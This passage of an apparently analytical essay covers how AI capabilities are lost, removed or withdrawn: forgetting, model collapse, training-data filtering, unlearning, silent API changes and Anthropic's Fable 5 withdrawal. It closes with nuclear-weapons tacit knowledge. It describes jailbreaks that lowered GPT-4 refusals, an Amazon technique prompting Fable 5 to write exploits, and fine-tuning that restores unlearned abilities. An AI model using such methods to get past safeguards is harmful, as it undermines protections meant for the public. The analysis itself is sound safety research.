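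*RL's Razor* (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised training by using each to train dozens of models, including language models and simulated robots, under a range of settings. Varying the settings guards against a common flaw in such comparisons, in which a method looks safe only because it taught the model very little. When both methods produced the same progress on the new task, reinforcement learning damaged old skills less. The gap was widest in mathematics, where even small gains from supervised training came with a sharp fall in other abilities. Models forgot more the further their answers drifted from those of the original model.

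*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin et al., 2025) found the same pattern in Llama and Qwen models across instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic. It traced the advantage to training on answers the model produces itself. These answers are already fairly likely under the model's current weights, so reinforcing them takes only a small adjustment, while an answer written by a person or another model may need a much larger one. Chen and colleagues also varied other parts of the method, such as an explicit penalty for drifting from the original model, and found that they did not explain the benefit.

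*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) trained one small Qwen model to answer scientific questions and examined its circuits, the groups of components that carry out particular computations. Reinforcement learning preserved more of the original circuits but learned the new task more slowly. Drift in the model's answers did not fully predict forgetting, which suggests that the drift identified in *RL's Razor* is a useful warning sign but not the whole mechanism.

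The most recent comparison, *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (October 2026), cites a study that found less forgetting under reinforcement learning when models learned a series of tasks that combined text with other media. It also notes that some theoretical comparisons give the two methods different targets, with one fitting only the new behaviour and the other a mixture that includes the old. Part of the apparent advantage may therefore come from the choice of target. The paper also describes self-distillation, in which a copy of the model that can see a worked example corrects the model's own attempts. This reduced forgetting without any reward.

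Forgetting probably won't limit how far AI capabilities can advance. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes how the Chinese company used reinforcement learning to improve a model with nearly 3 trillion weights across hundreds of subjects at once. Moonshot reports gains in every subject. Training on all the subjects together works rather like replay, since earlier material stays in the training data.

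### Model collapse

Training on text written by earlier models can also make a model less capable. The internet now contains a lot of AI-written text, and developers use some of it to train new models. In *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write new text, trained a second model on that text, and repeated the process. The later models were worse at predicting real articles. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, one ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

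Rare things disappear first, and a bell curve is enough to show why. Suppose a computer draws $n$ measurements from a curve with variance $\sigma^2$, fits a new curve to them with the standard maximum-likelihood formula, draws $n$ measurements from the new curve, and so on. The expected variance after $k$ rounds is

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_k^2] = \sigma^2 \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^k$$

With 100 measurements in each round, the expected variance after 100 rounds is 37% of the original. Each sample tends to miss the extremes, so the next curve makes them even less likely. If technical skills behaved the same way, a model's knowledge of an obscure programming language would fade long before its knowledge of a popular one.

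This result depends on discarding the real data. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a tenth of the original data in every round, the models degraded only slightly. In their reply, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that developers add to their internet data each year rather than replace it. They proved that, in a simple statistical model, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulate, the error never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64, times that of the first generation. Their experiments with language models and image generators showed the same contrast.

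In the later paper *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues showed mathematically that a small fixed share of poor synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows, even when real data is kept. This harm is weaker and compatible with the reply to Shumailov and colleagues, because performance levels off rather than getting steadily worse. Developers can also filter synthetic data, for instance by keeping only programs that run correctly, but the simplest versions of these mathematical models leave out that step.

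Model collapse is a poor reason to expect AI capability to fall, because it affects only new models, and a company whose latest model had deteriorated could go back to its previous model and saved data. Developers still have reason to manage their data carefully to avoid it.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

In data filtering, developers remove text on a dangerous subject before pre-training, hoping the model won't learn that subject but will otherwise be normal. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most thorough public tests of this method. It dealt with biology that could help someone make a biological weapon, and used fairly harmless questions as a proxy for the real danger.

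The team filtered the training text in two steps. A program first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. A small language model could then read the flagged documents and decide which to exclude. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training. The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one). One model was trained on unfiltered text. For the most heavily filtered model, the team used the word list alone, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage.

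A model can score 46% on WMDP-Bio, the multiple-choice benchmark usually used to test such knowledge, by always picking the longest answer. O'Brien and colleagues therefore left out questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a version in which the model had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. On this version the filtered models did no better than guessing, though their general knowledge and common sense were about as good as the unfiltered model's.

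The team then tried to undo the filtering with further training on biological text. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards that developers add after training. Further training on unrelated, harmless text did not undo the filtering either, but it quickly weakened the safeguards added after training. This matters because businesses routinely adapt models for innocent purposes.

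O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not much in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run a short retraining could probably run a longer one. They think the harder part may be getting suitable data. The WMDP question sets and their accompanying material cost more than $200,000 to make, even though they cover mostly harmless knowledge, and dangerous material would presumably require rarer expertise. This argument is weaker for a state with its own weapons scientists than for an amateur.

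Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information supplied to it after training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models a passage containing each answer, and the filtered models did well. Filtering had removed facts but not the ability to read and reason, so a filtered model connected to a search engine might find the missing facts. The team points out that a person with the same search engine could find them too, which limits how much the model adds. That argument seems weaker when the answer has to be pieced together from many documents than when it is in one. One of the later safeguards helped with supplied passages, but no combination of defences held against every attack the team tried.

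The limit can be useful to companies that keep their weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a company could filter its model's training data and then connect the model to a restricted library for approved scientists. Only those scientists would have the ability, and the company could withdraw it by closing the library.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, because an otherwise harmless document can contain dangerous facts and models can learn from surprisingly little text. GPT-2, an early language model, picked up basic French from a few phrases quoted in English pages. Rathi and Radford trained models of up to 1.8 billion weights, trying to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology.

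The largest filtered models scored at about chance on medical entrance and licensing questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. An unfiltered model would need less than one seven-thousandth as much computing to predict medical text as well as a token-filtered model, and about one thirtieth as much to match a document-filtered one. The effect also grew with model size. If that continued at the frontier, a developer could keep increasing the computing used in training while the model gained very little of the filtered skill. It is far from certain that the trend would continue, since today's leading models are hundreds of times larger or more.

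Both experiments removed facts from a fairly separate branch of knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but does little against broad tendencies such as using toxic language. Hacking is an awkward case because it draws on both facts about particular software flaws and general programming skill, which customers want.

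### What filtering did to Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot provided the best evidence so far on hacking in a large commercial model. While developing Kimi K3.1 Pro, it noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that nobody had set out to teach this. The skill came from security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both before releasing the weights but kept the general coding tasks.

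It then tested whether versions trained with and without the removal could exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. A model passed if it got its own code running on the target within three attempts. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores for these versions, the previous model, K3, and an open rival from DeepSeek, another Chinese company.

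| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% of tasks to 19%. But without it, K3.1 Pro would have scored 57.2 points higher than K3, and the removal eliminated only 9.5 points of that gain, about a sixth. The filtered K3.1 Pro is therefore still a much better hacking tool than K3. K3's low score doesn't seem to be specific to Moonshot's test. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that a British and American study gave it 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models.

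One likely reason the effect was so much smaller than in *Deep Ignorance* is that Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, so the weights already contained whatever K3 had learned about hacking. Another is that hacking overlaps with programming. A model that gets better at reading code, running programs and fixing its own mistakes will probably get better at exploiting flaws, even without any training on hacking.

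Moonshot's stated aim was also modest. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* reports that the company did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It seems to have met that aim. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a Chinese news report, lists two other hacking tests. K3.1 Pro scored 74.7 on one, where the leading closed models scored between 83 and 100, and 20.7 on the other, where they scored between 30.4 and 42.4.

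For attackers who rely on open models, the removal made less than a 9.5-point difference. DeepSeek's model had already scored 85.7%, so an unfiltered K3.1 Pro would have raised the best open score in the table by 4.8 points. Moonshot prevented that small increase on one test, and only for as long as no other developer releases a better open model.

### Unlearning a finished model

Retraining a large model from scratch is extremely expensive, so developers strongly prefer to remove an ability from the model they already have. Unlearning methods usually train on two sets of text at once. Training disrupts the model's internal activity on text about the unwanted subject and keeps it as close as possible to the original on text about everything else. A successful method produces low scores on the unwanted subject and normal scores elsewhere, and several methods now do this on ordinary tests.

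The removal tends not to last. O'Brien and colleagues say that a few hundred or fewer steps of further training can consistently undo existing techniques. Rathi and Radford found their filtered models ten times as resistant as models treated with a leading unlearning method. They conclude from the wider literature that an ability is extremely hard to remove once a pre-trained model has it. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026), which seeks a better method, also notes that much of the information can remain in the weights after apparent removal.

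A 2023 study quoted by O'Brien and colleagues offers an explanation, finding that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities, which makes them seem to have changed while leaving them largely intact. Unlearning lowers expressed performance much more reliably than latent capability. It still helps against a casual website user who can't alter the model, but it offers far less protection against someone who has the weights and the skill to modify them.

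A low score after unlearning is also weak evidence that the ability is gone, because someone with more time or a better idea than the testers might still restore it. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks than theirs probably exist.

Removal is harder to confirm in recent AI products, because many of them keep notes, search documents and use other software. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) survey the field as of September 2026 in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*. They find that how successful a method appears depends on which recovery tests are used, and that testing a model alone cannot establish that information has been removed from the whole system. The information may survive in the system's memory, or a later update may bring it back. They recommend that developers keep checking whether it has returned.

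### The copy that still works

Engineers routinely save a model's weights as ordinary computer files before and during training, so training doesn't have to destroy the earlier version. If training on legal tasks damages Lantern's ability to find flaws in COBOL programs, its developer can restore that ability the same day by loading last month's file. Blending old and new weights, as Thede and colleagues did, also requires the old ones. Customers of a closed service can use the earlier version only if the company offers it.

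A developer that deliberately removes a capability may also still have a version of the model that retains it. Moonshot could measure the effect of its filtering only because it had an unfiltered version, which solved 90.5% of the tasks. Unless Moonshot has deleted that version, the removal limits people who download K3.1 Pro but not Moonshot itself, its government if it demanded the file, or a thief who copied it. O'Brien and colleagues went further and published their unfiltered model with the filtered ones so that other researchers could compare them. This did little harm because the model was weaker than open models already available. Publishing both versions of a frontier model would defeat the purpose of filtering.

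When a developer removes a dangerous ability from a model, security planners need to know what happened to the earlier weights. If the developer had already published them, attackers can still use copies that have the ability. If it kept them private, the removal works only as long as nobody steals them. A developer that filters the training data from the start has no earlier weights to steal, unless it also trains an unfiltered version for comparison.

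## Declines and withdrawals in deployed systems

People who use a commercial AI service can't inspect its weights, so when its answers get worse they have to guess why. The company may have retrained the model, changed the harness or broken something on its servers. It can also withdraw the model. All of these have happened to leading models since 2023, and most of the declines with known dates lasted days or weeks.

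### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

The best-known report of a decline is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023). It compared two snapshots, or dated versions, of GPT-4 that OpenAI was then offering, one from March 2023 and one from June. The researchers asked both whether each of 500 numbers was prime and told them to reason step by step. The March snapshot was right 97.6% of the time and the June snapshot 2.4%. GPT-3.5, an older model, improved from 7.4% to 86.8%.

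A score of 2.4% is strange for yes-or-no questions, because random guessing would score about 50%. A model that had only lost the ability to recognise primes should also score near 50%, unless it gave one answer much more often than the other.

*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a reply by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology, found that GPT-4's default guess had changed. All 500 numbers in the original test were prime, so "yes" was always correct. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers, the March snapshot almost always guessed that a number was prime, and the June snapshot almost always guessed that it was composite. In most cases neither did the arithmetic. The March snapshot would list the right divisors to try and then, without trying any, state that none of them worked. The new default sharply lowered GPT-4's score on primes and would have sharply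 raised its score on composites.

The reply has a gap because Narayanan and Kapoor left out composites with a factor below 30, so their test gave no credit for recognizing that 1,535 is divisible by 5. Chen and colleagues later added ordinary composites, many with small factors, to their own test, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84% to 51%. A model that always guesses "prime" would get 50% on an even mix, so the March snapshot probably had some real skill with easy numbers. The June snapshot mostly skipped the reasoning it had been told to do, and the average answer shrank from 821 characters to about 4. That is a fall in expressed performance, and a different prompt might have restored the skill.

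The programming result was also mostly about presentation. Chen and colleagues submitted GPT-4's unedited answers to 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. The share that ran and passed fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June snapshot put formatting marks around its code. AI as Normal Technology points out that the first version of the Chen paper didn't check whether the code between the marks was correct. In a later revision, the researchers removed the extra text and resubmitted the code, and the June snapshot's pass rate rose sharply. A person could easily have deleted the marks, but a company feeding the answers straight into other software would have had a broken product.

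Narayanan and Kapoor explain this by saying that models get their capabilities from pre-training, which is too expensive to repeat, while later fine-tuning mostly changes behaviour. CapTrack measured losses in mathematics and programming after further training, which suggests that this explanation is too simple as a general rule. It still seems the best account of what happened to GPT-4 in 2023.

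A less famous result in the same paper matters more for misuse. The researchers used a popular jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards, to ask 100 questions that the models were supposed to refuse. GPT-4 answered 78% of them directly in March and 31% in June, while GPT-3.5 still answered 96% in June. The jailbreak became less effective on GPT-4 after the update, but a better prompt might have worked.

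### Anthropic's two postmortems

In early 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, began complaining that it had become less intelligent. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which the company published that April, traced the complaints to three separate changes.

| Change | In force | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April (34 days) | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
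| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April (15 days) | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April (4 days) | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Effort controls how long the model works on a problem before answering. Anthropic lowered the default because the program sometimes took so long at the high setting that it seemed frozen. Users could raise the effort again with a command, but most kept the new default, even after Anthropic added notices about the setting.

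The bug came from a change meant to save money. When someone returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once. Instead, it cleared the reasoning again at every later step, so the model kept editing code with no record of why it had made its earlier edits. Users described the model as forgetful and repetitive.

The instruction told the models to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Anthropic later deleted lines from the instructions one at a time to see the effect of each. On one evaluation, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both performed 3% worse with this line included. Anthropic gives no other figure for the size of any of the three effects, and this one comes from only one of several tests, so it's a poor guide to how much worse the product felt to users.

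Anthropic's tests showed a slight loss from the lower effort setting, which the company accepted in exchange for speed. The tests missed the bug because it appeared only in sessions that had sat idle, and two unrelated experiments hid it from the staff who were looking for it. The instruction passed several weeks of testing because Anthropic's initial tests didn't include the one that later showed the drop. The changes also reached different customers on different dates, so user reports looked like the usual complaints.

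All three changes were to the harness and its settings, not to any model's weights. Latent capability therefore did not change, but expressed performance fell for people using Claude Code and two related products. Anthropic says the changes did not affect its API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the models directly, so an attacker could still have used the models at full strength there.

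*A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the infrastructure that runs Anthropic's models, which did affect API customers. From 5 August 2025, the first fault sent some requests for Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long documents. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The second put Thai or Chinese characters into some English answers, and the third sometimes discarded the most probable next word. Anthropic had fixed the last of them by 18 September. Its evaluations had revealed little of the problem, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes.

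Anthropic denies in both postmortems that it degraded its models on purpose. Outsiders cannot verify most of this. The accounts are detailed and embarrassing enough to be fairly credible, but a customer in August 2025 could not have distinguished a server fault from a cheaper model served under the same name.

### Changes behind an unchanged name

Researchers have since found cheap ways to notice that a service has changed. One of the cheapest is in Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. Some services report, along with each token of an answer, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the likeliest tokens. The team sent each service the single letter "x" every hour and recorded these numbers for the first token of the reply. They vary a little even when nothing has changed, so the test compares averages over two periods:

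$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Here $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are the average log probabilities of token $i$ in the first and second periods, and $n$ is the number of different tokens. In experiments on small models whose weights the researchers controlled, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year per service.

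The team monitored 189 services from 10 providers for over four months and flagged 37 probable changes. None was at OpenAI, and 34 involved open-weight models hosted by third parties. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details. The method can't show whether any of the 37 changes was an improvement or a decline, or whether it came from a new model or new hardware.

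Most services don't report these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect model changes without them, using prompts for which two next tokens are almost exactly tied. At the lowest randomness setting, a model nearly always picks the most likely token, but when two are tied, its choice varies. Even a tiny change in the weights breaks the tie, and the model then gives only one of the two answers. The researchers find such prompts by sending random ones three times each and keeping those that get different replies. They tried the method on 131 services and found suitable prompts for most.

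*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports the results of asking Claude Sonnet 5 every day when its training data ended. The model usually answered January 2026, but on six days that September it answered the end of August. Its writing also changed on exactly those days, which suggests that Anthropic was serving a different model or configuration under the same name. The scores it gave to presidential actions hardly changed, so there is no sign that users got a worse model.

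Larger changes in behaviour also occur. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), which tested how chatbots respond to users with delusional beliefs, found that two ChatGPT models accessed through the same API behaved very differently in early October than in mid-August. It also found large differences between the API and the chat window, though OpenAI presents the two as the same or nearly the same. A safety test run through one may therefore poorly predict behaviour in the other. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) found that models with the same name can differ depending on which company hosts them.

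These silent changes could hurt defenders who use a hosted model to write or check code. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test one day, but the version it wrote the next day failed a test of safe encoding. This is thin evidence that Anthropic changed anything, because it is only one function and a model's output varies from run to run anyway.

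A change can also affect what a model refuses to do, even when normal use doesn't reveal it. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice, some of it harmful. One could reason before answering. With reasoning off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share of the training advice rose, but with reasoning on they looked normal until that share reached 90%. If commercial models work the same way, turning down reasoning effort to save money could weaken a model's refusals as well as its skill. Nobody has shown that this has happened in a commercial service.

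### Retired and restricted models

Companies also retire old models. In 2023, according to AI as Normal Technology, OpenAI kept its snapshots available for only a few months, then required developers to switch to newer ones. Retiring a model doesn't normally delete its weights. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Customers lose access to a retired model unless the company brings it back, but its latent capability remains in the stored weights.

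Retiring a model is unlikely to hinder attackers much, because companies usually do it after a better model has come out. The exception is a model that was easier to misuse than its replacement. Someone who depended on the 2023 jailbreak would have lost available capability when OpenAI retired the March snapshot of GPT-4, even though the June snapshot was newer.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave access to Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. Nobody outside that group lost anything they already had, so this was not a withdrawal, although it is sometimes counted as one. The capability of the best existing system rose, while the capability available to everyone else stayed the same. Restricting a new model in this way prevents a rise in available capability, which can be as useful to a planner as a fall, as long as no rival releases something similar.

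The restriction on ordinary customers changed form on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 has classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each conversation for dangerous requests about cyber security. When one blocks a request, the service tells the user and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

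A Fable 5 customer can therefore use the newest model for most work and a weaker one for hacking within a single conversation. The newest model's latent capability is unchanged. For as long as Anthropic runs the classifiers, expressed performance is lower on the blocked tasks, and so is available capability for anyone who can't bypass the classifiers. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many requests that are probably harmless, including some from programmers doing legitimate security work, so that a user who gets slightly past them still can't reach anything very dangerous.

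### The order to withdraw Fable 5

Three days after the release, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw both models. In a letter dated 12 June, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told the company that it needed a licence to export or transfer them "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Bloomberg obtained the letter, and its report in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), quotes the passage in full. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), the company had 90 minutes to comply.

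Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in that time, so it shut both models down for every customer. Its other models stayed available, as Anthropic told customers that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The restrictions were then lifted in stages.

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | On general release | Open to selected partners |
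| 12 June | Off for all customers | Off for all customers |
| 26 June | Still off | US government approves its return to listed organisations |
| 30 June | Export controls end | Export controls end |
| 1 July | Back on general release | Back for a set of US organisations, with talks about others |

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software flaws and writing code to exploit one of them. Anthropic says it tested other models on the same tasks. It reports that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot, which usually publishes its models' weights. Anthropic had an interest in that result. But if it's right, attackers could already get what the technique offered from other models, so the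 shutdown didn't deprive them of it.

The government could reasonably have worried more about the next jailbreak than about this one. Fable 5 has the same hacking ability as Mythos 5, and Anthropic accepts that someone will probably eventually find a jailbreak that unlocks a wide range of it. Taking the model offline removes that risk for as long as it stays offline. Lutnick did not make this argument in the letter, and the specific danger he had in mind is still unclear.

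For most customers, available capability fell for nearly three weeks to the level of Opus 4.8 or whichever rival they preferred. If Fable 5 was the best public model at general tasks, as seems likely, the public frontier fell too. This is a real case of a system leaving the set of available models, as the imaginary Lantern did. But the public frontier in hacking can hardly have moved, because Fable 5 had already been passing those requests to Opus 4.8. The frontier of all existing systems didn't fall, since Anthropic still had the weights and brought the same models back.

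The organisations using Mythos 5 for defence probably lost the most. They went without it for at least two weeks, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss set back the cyber capabilities of American allies. Attackers had mostly been unable to use the strongest parts of the model, so the order may have made their attacks slightly more effective while defenders lacked it. I know of no measurement of this effect.

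Fable 5 returned with an added classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days some users complained of worse performance. The extra interruptions could explain these complaints, since each one switches the task to a weaker model, but so could the ordinary variation that made the Claude Code complaints hard to interpret.

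Whether a government could do this again depends partly on the law. Lutnick relied on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a regulation on exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the approach novel, because the Commerce Department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes a similar point about AI, that a user sends a question and gets an answer but never receives the weights. A customer with employees in Canada sued over the order in June.

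The order worked within hours despite the legal doubts, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the restrictions again. According to S&P Global (2026), a senior Commerce official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. When a few companies in one country run the best models, their government can limit the AI capability available to the public, at least for a few weeks.

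Shutting down a model still doesn't remove the answers it has already given. Anyone who used Fable 5 between 9 and 12 June kept its answers, including any flaws it had found in their software. With enough answers, a rival can also train its own model to imitate the original, a process called distillation. Three days is a short time to collect that many, but users would have far more answers from a model withdrawn after a year.

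### Why nobody can recall open weights

The order worked because Anthropic's customers ran the model on computers that Anthropic controlled. People who download an open-weight model run it on their own machines, so to recall it a government would have to find and erase every copy, including those in other countries.

The developer can remove the files from its website and stop hosting the model, which makes it harder to get for people who haven't downloaded it yet. It can change the licence, but a criminal will ignore that. US export rules offer little help either because, as Harvard Law Review notes, they exempt software that has already been widely distributed.

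Only people who hold an open model's files have this permanence. Of the 37 probable changes that Chauvin and colleagues detected, 34 were in open-weight models that customers were renting from a hosting company. Those customers could lose performance overnight, just as users of Claude Code did. Someone with a private copy can check that the files haven't changed since they downloaded them, and can keep the same harness and settings for years.

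## Technologies that were lost or given up

Most technologies, unlike a downloaded model, depend on people who know how to build and repair them. When those people retire, a country can lose the ability to make something it made for years. The best-studied example is the nuclear bomb, which is also a standard example of an invention that cannot be undone.

### What the blueprints leave out

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, by the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), challenges the view, which Bostrom shares, that people cannot un-invent a technology. It distinguishes explicit knowledge, which can be put into words, diagrams or computer files, from tacit knowledge, which people have not written down and perhaps could not. Nobody learns to ride a bicycle by reading instructions, for example. Tacit knowledge passes from person to person through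 practice, and it dies out if one generation stops practising without training the next.

If every country stopped designing and making nuclear weapons for about two generations, much of the practical skill involved would be lost, even though the drawings would survive. Anyone starting again would have to partly reinvent the weapons, and might not find it easier the second time.

*Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie 1996) reprints the study with its evidence, which begins at the wartime laboratory in Los Alamos, New Mexico. By early 1943, physicists understood the principle of the bomb well enough to teach it in five lectures. The first plan provided for 43 people, but less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Some of them filled gaps in the physics, but many of the hardest problems were in practical engineering.

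The two sociologists also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. By then, designers had simulation programs of up to a million lines of code, but they said it took judgement to know when to trust them. They considered a prediction "pretty good" if it came within 25% of the measured explosive power. A newcomer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer had tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook and found that he couldn't.

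These witnesses had a reason to stress their own judgement, since they had developed it through nuclear tests and some of them opposed a test ban. But neither colleagues who favoured a ban nor the laboratories' computer specialists denied the role of tacit knowledge. A more serious limitation is that most of the designers had worked on compact, sophisticated weapons with little margin for error, so their experience may not apply to crude ones.

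The spread of the atomic bomb is another test of whether explicit knowledge is enough to build one. If it were, a country with good drawings should have needed much less time than the Americans did.

| Country | Programme began | First test | Years taken | Had staff from an earlier programme | Tried to copy an earlier bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
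| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No evidence of it |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | No | No evidence of it |

The Soviet team had a detailed diagram and description from Klaus Fuchs, a spy at Los Alamos, but the team's leader later said that they hardly reduced the experimental work. Britain had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos. British planners first expected to need fewer than 400 staff for all atomic energy research, but by 1952 they had over 5,000.

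The dates are weaker evidence than they look, because each country also had to produce its own nuclear material, which was usually a much bigger job than designing the weapon. Each country's first test also seems to have worked, which counts against the view that tacit knowledge is everything. Livermore, the second American laboratory, did fail in its first two tests, in 1953, despite having access to Los Alamos's documents, but it had deliberately chosen a different design.

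Iraq is a better test of whether money and published knowledge can replace skill. According to MacKenzie's 1997 essay in the London Review of Books, Iraq's nuclear weapons programme employed up to 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, searched all the available literature and bought equipment from Western companies. By 1991, after more than a decade, it still had no bomb. The main weakness was a shortage of skilled people, though an Israeli air raid in 1981 had also disabled a reactor that Iraq may have been counting on.

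An experiment at Livermore in the 1960s suggests the opposite. The laboratory asked three young physicists with no experience of nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources, and they succeeded, according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*. But they were not asked to build the weapon, which was the step the national programmes had struggled with most.

MacKenzie and Spinardi give reasons to limit their argument. Anyone starting again would know that a weapon could be built. The civilian nuclear industry and makers of conventional explosives would have preserved some of the relevant skills, and a crude weapon might take less skill to build. They compare tacit knowledge to friction, which slows things down. That seems about right, and a delay of several years could still be valuable to a planner.

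### Weapons scientists without weapons to test

The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, and its laboratories turned to maintaining old weapons. Gusterson (2005), an anthropologist, describes the result over three generations of weapons scientists as "involution". Training became longer and more formal, but trainees had no new designs to see through to production. Even a change of glue in an ageing weapon could alarm a design team. In Slate's *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing*, the head of the agency responsible for the weapons said that the designers still working who had taken a weapon from concept to service would all fit on one bus.

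An earlier three-year pause in testing, which began in 1958, shows how staff can lose skill without noticing. Some of the people the sociologists interviewed remembered colleagues trusting their simulations more as experienced staff left. When testing resumed, one test showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated how ageing affected many of their weapons.

The Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* gives a more hopeful account of the nuclear weapons laboratories, in which new experiments and faster computers helped them recruit and train another generation of scientists. Those scientists may understand the physics better than their predecessors did and still have less practice in producing a new weapon.

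### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a secret material used in some American nuclear warheads. In the early 1990s the government decided to stop making it and to dismantle the plant. In 2000 it decided to start again, because it needed Fogbank to refurbish the W76, a warhead carried on submarines. By then, according to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) had lost virtually all its institutional knowledge of how to make the material. The NNSA did not succeed in making it again until spring 2008.

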